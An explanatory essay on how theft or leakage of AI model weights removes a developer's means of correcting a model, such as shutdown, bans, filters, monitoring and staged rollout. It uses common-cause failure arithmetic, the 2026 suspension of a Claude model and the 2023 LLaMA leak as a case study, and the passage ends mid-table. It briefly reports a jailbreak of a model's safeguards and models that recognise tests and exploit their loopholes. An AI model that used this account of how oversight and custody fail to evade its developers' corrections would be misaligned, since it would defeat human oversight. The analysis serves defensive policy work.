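# How theft or leakage of AI model weights removes several ways of correcting a model at once

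## What are model weights, and how does a developer correct a model after release?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep these files private and let people use the models over the internet, so they can later withdraw a model, limit who uses it or replace it with a repaired version. If someone steals or leaks the weights, the company loses all of these options at once for the copies that got out. Safety engineers call the failure of several safeguards from one shared cause a common-mode failure.

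### The file and what it costs

A large model is a neural network, made up of layers of connected simple processing units. A weight is a number that represents the strength of one connection, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by a large international panel. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold whatever the model has learned.

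Once saved, a model's weights are ordinary data on a disk. A saved copy from one point in training or release is called a checkpoint. A copy is identical bit for bit, so it can do everything the original can. Taking a copy leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

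Producing a model's weights is expensive. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, costs far less. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Generating text takes about two per weight for every token that comes out. Suppose the 100-billion-weight model uses all its weights on every token and learned from 10 trillion tokens:

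- training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations
- one answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations

Generating the answer takes one thirty-billionth of the computation used in training. Running the model still requires several data-centre chips, because all 200 gigabytes of weights have to stay in fast memory, and serving millions of people requires many more. But anyone who obtains the file doesn't have to pay for training.

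### Who holds the copies

With hosted access, people use a model through the developer's servers and never receive the weights. They might type into a chatbot or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job) without giving them the weights.

With open weights, by contrast, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Researchers and small companies benefit greatly because they can study and adapt a model they could not afford to train. But the release is permanent. Download sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can roll back the copies people have already saved.

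Restricted sharing falls in between. The developer gives the weights to chosen recipients, such as a cloud company that serves the model to its own customers or a research group that has agreed to a licence. Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers on such terms in 2023, before it leaked. The developer's remaining control depends on the recipient. A cloud company under contract will probably take a model offline when asked, but many laboratories that each have their own copy are much harder to direct, whatever the licence terms.

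### Three families of correction

A correction option is any action that can still reduce harm after someone finds a fault or danger in a model. These options fall into three groups.

Recall means withdrawing a model from use, up to shutting down or deleting every copy. It can be quicker than recalling a contaminated batch of spinach, because users with hosted access have no copies of the model to return.

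Staged rollout means widening access step by step, so that problems appear while few people have the model. Phone makers do this when they send a new operating system to a small share of handsets first and stop if those start crashing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did something similar with its Mythos model. It revealed Mythos in April 2026 but kept models of that class from the public, partly because it thought their skill at getting around cybersecurity defences made them too dangerous to release. A public version followed in June, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

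The third family is developer-enforced correction, a change that the developer imposes on a model already in use. The developer might release a retrained version, add a filter, limit usage or ban an account. If the developer hosts the model, it can do this without the user's cooperation. Many of these changes are made in the software around the model rather than in the weights. They may alter the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, the classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers), or the routing that determines which model handles a request.

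Users often can't tell when a developer has used this power. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access through an API. None published enough for an outsider to check that the model it was serving was the one described in its safety documents. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in continuous use from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. Anthropic drew criticism in June 2026 for quietly downgrading certain requests made to its most capable model, and changed course. These are fair complaints about transparency, but they are also decent evidence of how complete a host's control is, since it can replace a model without users noticing.

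### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers need ways to correct a model after release because testing beforehand catches only some faults. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

Testing before release misses some faults, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version had liked it. But people tend to like flattery, which makes their approval an unreliable test. Some expert testers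 had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

By Sunday, April 27, live use had made the fault obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A limited rollout had not alerted OpenAI to the fault, but the company could still correct it by reversing the update for everyone.

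O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, give several reasons to expect testing to miss more problems. The tools for assessing risk are immature, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can test. Some faults only appear when a model interacts with other systems or faces determined attackers, and some harms take time to develop. They also raise the possibility that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. That was mostly conjecture in 2023, but by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues had reported that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

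A second problem is that a released model can become more capable while its weights stay the same, because people keep finding new ways to use it. They connect it to outside tools, write software that lets it plan and act over many steps, or discover better ways of prompting it. Better testing before release wouldn't solve this, because a test can't cover a tool that hasn't been invented yet. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), both the generative AI profile from the US standards agency NIST and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for monitoring after deployment.

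### The Deployment Corrections framework

O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, at a time when there was very little public work on what to do once a dangerous model was already out. It is an early statement of the idea, and it borrows heavily from the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. They sort the available measures into five categories:

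1. User restrictions. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or falls back to a list of approved users while everyone else loses access.
2. Frequency limits. It caps the number of prompts per hour, the total number of users, or the number of applications that run on the model.
3. Capability restrictions. It filters dangerous outputs, reduces how much text the model can handle at once, withdraws fine-tuning, or retrains the model to suppress a skill such as pathogen design. (The authors note that one standard retraining method steers a model away from dangerous answers without actually removing the ability.)
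4. Use-case restrictions. It forbids high-stakes applications and penalises customers who break the rule, or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing.
5. Shutdown. It pulls the model from the market, powers down the machines, or destroys the model and its associated data.

Developers can combine these. An outside auditor might keep the right to fine-tune a model after ordinary customers have lost it.

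The process around the measures has four phases: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Much depends on preparation, when the developer works out what might go wrong, sets thresholds for action, decides who has the authority to shut the model down, and arranges fallbacks for customers who can't go without it. Monitoring draws on usage data, repeated testing and outside reports, including newspaper stories. During execution, the developer contains the incident and then repairs the underlying fault. Containment may be as simple as disabling one account, but it may also come too late. If a user has already circulated a pathogen design, banning that user won't undo its release. In follow-up, the developer decides whether to restore service and looks for whatever let the fault through.

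One of their invented cases shows how small a correction can be. After a long stretch of safe commercial use, Company A raises the hourly limit on prompts customers can send to its model. People had been experimenting with software that runs the model in a loop as an autonomous agent, but the old limit kept stopping it several minutes into each hour. With the new limit the agents work, and startups sell them widely. Then journalists discover that opposition forces are using them to destabilise a small country's government. Separately, a network of agents turns out to be using hacking and targeted phishing to look for trade secrets about US computer chips.

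The company's security team restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in areas such as energy and the emergency services. It tells customers, government agencies and other developers about the incident. Several months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking, it lifts the limit again. The developer did not need to retrain the model, because the danger came from combining the model with outside software and a generous limit, and the developer controlled the limit.

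O'Brien and colleagues' framework covers models that people reach through an interface, such as GPT-4 or Claude. For openly released models such as BLOOM or Llama 2, they call the restrictions "largely unenforceable". They therefore recommend first, as a prerequisite, that developers keep control of access. Where a partner company has the weights, the developer should require that partner to make its corrections too.

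They also worried that a company might be unwilling to withdraw a model that customers had built into their businesses. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had come to depend on either.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a government order raised the question of how a developer can correct a model after release. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

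The US government responded on June 12 with an export control directive barring foreign nationals from both models. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The response was similar to the one in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on June 26, and public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

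The recall is weak evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a narrow bypass, and found in its own tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites people close to the matter as saying that government agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch only days before its release. The recall is much better evidence that recall and repair can work at scale, because Anthropic took a very widely used model away from everyone, changed its safeguards and restored access in under three weeks.

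Anthropic could do that because it and its cloud partners held every copy of the weights. Some customers reached Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, but those companies could also switch access off and on. All these corrections require exclusive custody, meaning that the developer, or parties it can direct, hold every copy of the weights. Millions of outsiders can use the model without affecting that custody, but it ends once any of them has the weights file.

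## Why can one theft defeat several corrections at once?

When only the developer holds a model's weights, it can ban an account, tighten a filter, restore an older version or switch the model off. These are separate defences against most faults. If a filter misses a dangerous answer, the company may still notice the user and ban them. Theft defeats all these defences at once because they act through machines the developer controls, and the stolen copy runs on someone else's. Nuclear engineers have studied this type of failure since the 1970s, and their calculations apply fairly well to AI.

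### Safeguards that fail together

Defence in depth means guarding against the same accident in several ways, so that safety holds even if some protections fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends it for AI because no single technique is reliable enough. Any one safeguard can only be so reliable, because people write the safety code and physical devices break down. Several safeguards together can be more reliable than any one of them. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a thousand.

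Safeguards often don't fail independently. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the sealant around some cables. The fire destroyed wiring that served several safety systems, including the emergency cooling for one reactor. Zio (2025), a reliability engineer, gives the fire as an example of many failures with one root cause, and warns that analysts who ignore such dependence will grossly underestimate the risk.

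Using different kinds of equipment helps, though not always. The Surry nuclear plant in Virginia had three backup pumps for feeding water to its steam generators, two with electric motors and one with a steam turbine. A power cut that stopped the motors would leave the turbine running. Analysts still found that all three pumps could fail at once if steam collected in them and stopped them moving water. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) cites the case. Most plant safety studies completed around that time had found that shared causes contributed significantly to the risk of reactor core damage.

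Software has a similar problem. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent repeat by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who used AI coding agents to produce 48 versions of the program with 23 different models. Those versions also shared many of their failures.

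Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the lecturers Rausand and Lundteigen say that engineers have never agreed on one definition, and reserve "common-mode" for a narrower class. The broad meaning is enough for discussing AI.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Engineers usually quantify the problem with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The model splits a component's failure rate, λ, into a fraction β from causes that make every copy of the component fail at once, and a fraction 1 − β from causes that affect only that component.

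Suppose a plant has two pressure sensors, either of which can raise the alarm, and staff test both at a regular interval τ. Rausand and Lundteigen give the average chance that neither will work when the plant needs it as roughly:

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The squared term covers the two sensors failing separately. The other term covers the shared cause.

In an invented example, each sensor develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a year, and staff test the sensors once a year. One sensor alone would be out of action about 1% of the time. Two fully independent sensors would both be out about 0.013% of the time, or 75 times less often. If β, the share of faults that disable both sensors at once, is 0.1, both would be out about 0.11% of the time. That is only nine times less often than one sensor alone, and about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

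A β of 0.1, or 10%, is high but plausible. The checklist in IEC 61508, a widely used industrial safety standard, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. An older checklist gives values from about 0.1% for the best arrangements to 30% for the worst. A third sensor wouldn't reduce this part of the risk, because engineers who use the model assume that a shared cause disables every sensor.

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for a developer's corrections. Let c be the chance, over some period, that a shared cause defeats all of them. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances that each one fails for reasons of its own. Either the shared cause occurs and everything fails, or it doesn't, and then all three have to fail separately:

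P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Nobody has measured these quantities at a real AI company, so the following numbers are invented. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten give 0.001 if they are independent. Add a shared cause with a chance of one in fifty (c = 0.02) and the result is about 0.021, which is 21 times worse. A developer who wants to bring that down could improve the safeguards, add more of them, or make the shared cause less likely:

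| Change | P(all fail) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0210 | – |
| Halve every p | 0.0201 | 4% |
| Add two more safeguards that each fail one time in ten | 0.0200 | 5% |
| Halve c | 0.0110 | 48% |

Even perfect safeguards would leave the figure at 0.02, because c sets a floor.

This depends on c being large compared with the product of the p's. If c were one in ten thousand, the result would be about 0.0011. Halving every p would then cut it by about 80%, while halving c would cut it by less than 5%. The case for worrying about theft therefore rests on judging that a developer is more likely to lose its weights than to see every correction fail independently. That becomes more plausible as the corrections improve, because excellent filters, quick rollbacks and careful monitoring bring the product of the p's close to zero, leaving c as most of the remaining risk.

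Engineers estimate β from expert judgement, checklists or records of past failures. Even nuclear plants have too few multiple failures to estimate it from their own records alone, so analysts following the IAEA guide pool events from many plants and reinterpret each one for the plant in question. AI companies have much less data to pool. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that c is low, because unnoticed thefts are not recorded.

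### What each correction needs

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic fault, and correcting it would prevent the failure from recurring. The coupling factor is whatever makes several items vulnerable to that fault, such as a common design, maintenance crew or room. At Browns Ferry, the candle started the fire, but the fire did so much damage because cables for different systems ran close together.

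In a theft of weights, the root cause might be a stolen password or an employee who takes a bribe. The coupling factor is that every correction works by changing something on computers the developer controls. This is easy to overlook because the corrections otherwise have little in common. A ban is an entry in an account database, a filter is a separate piece of software, and a rollback swaps one weights file for another. Safety analysts usually assume that equipment of completely different kinds won't fail from a common cause, though according to the IAEA guide they should check for identical parts inside.

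Suppose someone outside the company has a complete copy of the weights and enough hardware to run it. The table shows what happens to each correction for that copy, first if the developer doesn't know about the theft and then if the weights are on the open internet.

| Correction | What it depends on | After a secret theft | After a public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Control of every machine running the model | Stops the developer's copies; the thief's copy keeps running | Stops the developer's copies; an unknown number keep running |
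| Account bans | Users having to log in | The thief needs no account | A banned user can download the file |
| Rate limits | Requests passing through the developer's servers | Only the thief's hardware limits use | Each holder's hardware sets the limit |
| Use monitoring | Records of prompts and answers | The developer sees nothing and doesn't know to look | The developer knows about the leak but still sees no private use |
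| Input and output filters | Software running around the model | Gone, unless the thief builds some | Gone, unless a host chooses to add some |
| Patched versions | The power to replace the model in service | The thief keeps the old version | Some holders may update; nobody can make the rest do so |
| Next stage of a rollout | Outsiders having to wait for access | The thief already has full access | Anyone with the hardware has full access |

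Theft most clearly defeats shutdown, the most drastic correction, because a developer can cut the power to its own machines but not to the thief's. Destroying the developer's copies could make things worse, because the thief would then have the only copy and the developer would have lost its best tool for studying what the model can do.

If someone had stolen Fable 5's weights before the suspension, they could have used the model during the two weeks when no paying customer could.

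Bans and rate limits fail because the thief is no longer a customer. The finer restrictions that O'Brien and colleagues list fail for the same reason. A host can reset a conversation after a certain number of prompts or stop the model from setting itself new goals in a loop, but these are server settings, which the thief controls on the stolen copy. Hardware still limits what the thief can do. A handful of chips can't serve millions of people, but a small group planning a cyberattack doesn't need that capacity.

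Monitoring has become more extensive as models have improved. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, to catch new ways around its safeguards and attacks spread over many requests that might each look innocent. The prompts that a thief types into a stolen copy never enter those logs. If the thief used to be a customer, the logs may even show less misuse than before, because a dangerous user has switched to the stolen copy.

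The gap between the product and the weights file is wider for filters than for any other correction. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival one. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 takes over such requests and lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones, so the switch protects people even if the older model tries to help. Before the launch, outsiders who were offered rewards spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a single trick that defeats all the safeguards) and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

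The weights file for Fable 5 doesn't contain the classifiers or the limits that distinguish one of Anthropic's products from another, so neither would hinder a thief. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. The public and two groups of vetted specialists would therefore get different levels of access to the same weights, and anyone who stole those weights would have a model with fewer outside restrictions than any of these groups would get.

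A developer can't patch a stolen copy of a model, which matters even when nobody means any harm. If someone had copied the weights of OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o before the company withdrew it, that copy would still flatter its users today. OpenAI's quick fix was to change the model's standing instructions, which aren't stored in the weights. The full fix was a different weights file, and the holder of the stolen copy would have had no way to get it. Bengio and colleagues draw the same contrast between hosted models, where the host can push a fix to everyone, and open models, where the developer can only hope that people install it.

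A staged rollout is the correction most exposed to an early theft. Its purpose is largely to give defenders time to find and repair holes before attackers have a tool as good as theirs. TechSpot reports that from April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to about 150 organisations, which found more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still staging releases in September, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. If someone had stolen the weights in the first week of the preview, an attacker could have searched for the same flaws at the same time as the defenders. The developer might not have known that the defenders had lost their head start, and would have kept planning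 the next stage as if nobody else had the model.

### The safeguards inside the file

A stolen copy does keep one layer of protection. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and that training changes the weights, so a newly stolen copy will still refuse much of what the original refused.

This doesn't help much against someone determined. Bengio and colleagues conclude that someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards much more easily than someone who only has hosted access. Many people won't have the skill or the motive, but Bengio and colleagues worry about those who do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of openly available text models that people have modified specifically to disable their safeguards. The developers of those models published the weights, but a stolen file gives its holder the same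 power over the model.

A stolen model may be worse than an openly released one of the same ability. Bengio and colleagues write that stolen weights would carry risks like those of open models, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". A developer that intends to publish its weights knows it will never get them back and can prepare. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that these didn't reach its threshold for high capability. A company that expects to host its model has less reason to do this. It can reasonably leave a dangerous ability in the weights and rely on a classifier to guard it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, provided the classifier and the weights stay together.

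All the corrections in the table stop working for the stolen copy as soon as someone can run it. How well developers can make safeguards resist removal and what happens to protections that decline over months are separate questions.

### Does the engineering term fit?

Some engineers would object to calling this a common-cause failure. The IAEA guide excludes failures that follow from a system's basic design, such as several pumps stopping because they share a power supply. Analysts should model that dependence explicitly and keep the common-cause category for connections they suspect but can't trace, such as a mistake in a maintenance manual. By that standard, exclusive custody of the weights is like the shared power supply, because every correction clearly depends on it and losing it is an event in its own right.

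Zio draws the boundary elsewhere and counts the failure of shared hardware outside the systems as a common cause, so the label depends on the textbook. The IAEA's distinction is still useful to a developer deciding how to estimate the risk. A hidden connection needs a statistical allowance like β, because nobody knows where it will appear. Here the connection is known to be custody of the weights, so the developer can list each correction, mark the ones that need custody, and estimate the chance of losing custody directly. In the formula above, c is best read as the chance of that specific event, and it needn't cover everything an analyst failed to foresee.

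A more serious objection is that none of the safeguards has failed. After a theft, the developer's filters and bans still work, and hundreds of millions of customers are as well protected as they were the day before. The pumps at Surry would have stopped pumping, whereas on this view the developer's safeguards all still work and have only lost coverage of one copy.

That is right, and it means the formula overstates the problem for some kinds of harm. Let s be the share of dangerous use that would take place on the stolen copy if there were one. For any given dangerous use, the chance that no correction reaches it becomes:

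c × s + (1 − c × s) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

With the earlier invented numbers and s at one in a hundred, the result is 0.0012, barely above the 0.001 for independent safeguards. With s at 1, it is 0.021 again. The result depends heavily on s, which varies with the type of harm. For a fault like flattery, which hurts ordinary users a little at a time, nearly all the damage happens on the developer's own service, where the corrections still work after a theft, so the stolen copy hardly matters. For a deliberate attack, s could be close to 1, because people who want to do something the developer would block have good reason to use the stolen copy instead.

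A leak may also harm services that developers still control. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the weights of Company B's best model leak. Company C runs a more capable model behind careful filters, which have worked well for six months. People use the leaked model to devise attacks on those filters faster than Company C can repair them, and Company C's model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. Company C considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but decides that attackers could use the leaked model to break into their accounts, so it shuts its model down for everybody.

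The case is fictional, but the mechanism is plausible. Bengio and colleagues also warn that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where those weaknesses are harder to find through a monitored service. If so, a leak can make corrections work less well as well as reduce their coverage, even at a company whose own weights did not leak. In the fictional case, the public leak also helps Company C, which uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defences before restoring its service.

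### Could anyone get the copy back?

A single thief's copy sits on a particular disk. Police might seize the machine, or a security team might catch the intruder before the transfer is complete. If the thief rents chips from a cloud company, the company could close the account and wipe the storage. These measures can't contain a public leak, because people usually share large files by torrent, where everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others and there is no central server to shut down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading across borders irreversibly once weights are out. Its priorities include tools for tracing harmful models in circulation, because prevention alone won't be enough by then.

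So a theft with one culprit is better than a leak in this respect. If the authorities had a one-in-four chance of destroying every copy before anyone used one, the effective value of c would fall from 0.02 to 0.015 and the total from 0.021 to 0.016. But even one in four may be too high. Somebody has to discover the theft and then identify the thief, who may be in a country that won't cooperate. They also have to be sure that no second copy exists, which is nearly impossible to prove for a file that fits on a portable drive.

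Recovery of this kind isn't really one of the developer's corrections either, because it relies on courts, police or intelligence agencies. It could also take months, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the evening the government's order arrived. The possibility of recovery is a good reason to look for thefts quickly, but it is a poor substitute for a shutdown that the developer can carry out alone.

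### What if the stolen model was harmless?

The formula gives the chance that every correction fails, not the chance of harm. Losing the corrections matters only if the model needs correcting. If someone steals a weak chatbot with no serious faults, the developer has a commercial problem, but the public is hardly affected. To get closer to estimating harm, one would multiply the formula's result by the chance that the model needs correcting and by the damage it could do in that case.

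Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar idea for open models called marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger society already faces from other models and technologies. In early 2026 they estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. A stolen model that is no better than one anyone can download adds little risk, because people who would misuse it already have an alternative. But Bengio and colleagues caution that the total risk can keep rising even if each new release adds little and looks acceptable next to the last one.

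This is the strongest objection, and it should limit how widely anyone applies the argument. Losing the weights of a frontier model matters far more than losing those of a three-year-old one. But a developer still has reason to worry about theft after its model passes its tests, because calling a model harmless when stolen can only mean that nobody had found a serious problem by then. Such judgments are sometimes wrong, as OpenAI's was about GPT-4o. And when people invent tools or prompts that make a released model more capable, the thief can use them too.

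The models more likely to be stolen are also more likely to need correction. Bengio and colleagues describe closed models as attractive targets because they are expensive to develop and, on average, more capable than open ones. Thieves will mostly want a company's newest and most capable model, which is also the one that people have had the least time to test and whose misuse could do the most damage. Multiplying the average chance of theft across a developer's models by their average danger would therefore underestimate the risk.

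## What did the LLaMA leak of 2023 show?

Meta announced its language model LLaMA for selected researchers, and a week later the model leaked to the public. Meta got websites to remove several copies but never regained control of the model. Few people have traced serious harm to the leak, partly because LLaMA was weak by today's standards. Outsiders also did a lot of useful work with the model that spring. The case is much better evidence of how weights spread than of how much damage a leak can do.

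### A week of restricted access

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced four versions of LLaMA, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), few researchers could afford to train and run large models, which held back work on problems such as bias, toxicity and misinformation. Meta said smaller models would let more people help. To "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", it attached a non-commercial licence and judged applications case by case. Academics, industrial laboratories and people in government or civil society worldwide could apply.

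Approved applicants received copies of the model's files, so any of them could pass the model on. On Friday, March 3, someone posted a torrent link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the link spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The same day, a user of Meta's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, proposed adding the torrent link to the official instructions to save bandwidth. The next day, another user proposed adding links to copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

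The leaked files probably came from someone Meta had approved, not from a break-in. The AI researcher Shawn Presser found that whoever made the torrent had accidentally left in a personal download link from Meta.

Meta did not deny the leak, which Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. The article quoted a Meta spokesperson who acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy. According to Guzman (2023), *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices.

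Restricted access had lasted seven days, hardly long enough for applicants to download and run the model, let alone report problems to Meta.

### What Meta could take down

The personal link in the torrent still worked, so Presser wrote a short script that used it. Under the name shawwn, he reported in *llama-dl* that the script downloaded all four versions in 98 minutes, while the torrent would have taken about six hours. The files totaled about 235 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of roughly 118 billion weights.

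Meta shut off the link a couple of hours after Presser published the script. It could do so quickly because it controlled the download. But Presser put a copy of the files on a commercial storage service and changed the script to download from there.

After that, Meta had to ask other companies for help. On March 6 it asked Hugging Face to remove the copies on Hugging Face's site, and Hugging Face complied. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also warned users not to upload the weights, although it said the takedown notice he posted came from GitHub.

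Two weeks later, on March 20, Meta asked GitHub to remove Presser's repository (a project's folder of files) on copyright grounds (*Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). The next day GitHub acted against 403 repositories, including copies that other users had made. Presser's repository held a script for downloading LLaMA, not the weights themselves, which had leaked 17 days before Meta's notice.

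GitHub reversed even that removal after the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright didn't protect the material, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarised a Business Insider report. Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. The counter-notice raised a problem for any developer that relies on copyright to recover its weights, because copyright generally protects what human authors create, and weights are set by a training algorithm.

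The takedowns did not affect the torrent, which had no single host to receive a notice, or the copies on people's own disks. They probably put off some casual users. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *llama-7b* page still offered the weights of the smallest version, with a note asking people to use them only if they had Meta's approval. That copy may have come from an approved recipient rather than the leak. The page showed ten downloads in the previous month, so there was little demand for it by then.

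### From data centre to laptop

Hardware limits what a thief can do with a stolen model, but it limited LLaMA's users less than people had expected. Programmers used quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs much less memory but loses some accuracy.

Storing each weight in one byte instead of two shrinks the largest LLaMA from 130 gigabytes to 65, small enough to fit on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. By March 5, a user of the forum Hacker News was running it this way on one rented chip for $1.50 an hour, according to a comment that Presser copied into his notes.

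On March 10 Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a program that could run LLaMA with each weight stored in four bits. This shrank the 7-billion-weight version from about 14 gigabytes to 4, and the 13-billion-weight version to just under 8. Willison (2023), a software developer, described in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* how he had both running on his laptop by the next morning. According to Meta, the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. Willison had thought it would be years before he could run a model like GPT-3 on his own computer.

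Other people soon got the smallest version running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and on a phone. The Raspberry Pi took about ten seconds per token, so a 1,000-token answer would have taken nearly three hours. These were mostly stunts, but the laptop versions were usable.

All this took ten days from the leak, and the laptop versions took eight. Estimates of who could use a stolen model should therefore allow for the hardware requirement to fall after the theft. It won't always fall far enough for the model to run on a laptop. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights would still need 500 gigabytes of memory at four bits per weight, which is more than most people's computers have, but a company or a state could easily get it.

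### Retraining for a few hundred dollars

The original LLaMA was not a chatbot. It predicted how a piece of text would continue, and needed further training to follow instructions reliably. On March 13 a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA with that training. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, explained how they did it:

1. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people.
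2. They used these as examples to prompt text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, to produce 52,000 more, for less than $500.
3. They trained LLaMA on the results for three hours on eight data-centre chips, for less than $100.

The five students on the Alpaca team then compared its answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. This was a small test by the model's own makers, and Alpaca had obvious weaknesses. For example, it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

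On March 30 a group from several universities released Vicuna, made by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Training cost about $300. The Vicuna Team (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, grade both models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at grading answers on coding and mathematics. They published Vicuna's weights for non-commercial use.

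The saving compared with training a model from the beginning was enormous:

| Model | Training the original LLaMA | Extra training | Extra training as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 82,000 chip-hours | 24 chip-hours | about 1/3,400 |
| Vicuna (13 billion weights) | 135,000 chip-hours | about 190 chip-hours | about 1/700 |

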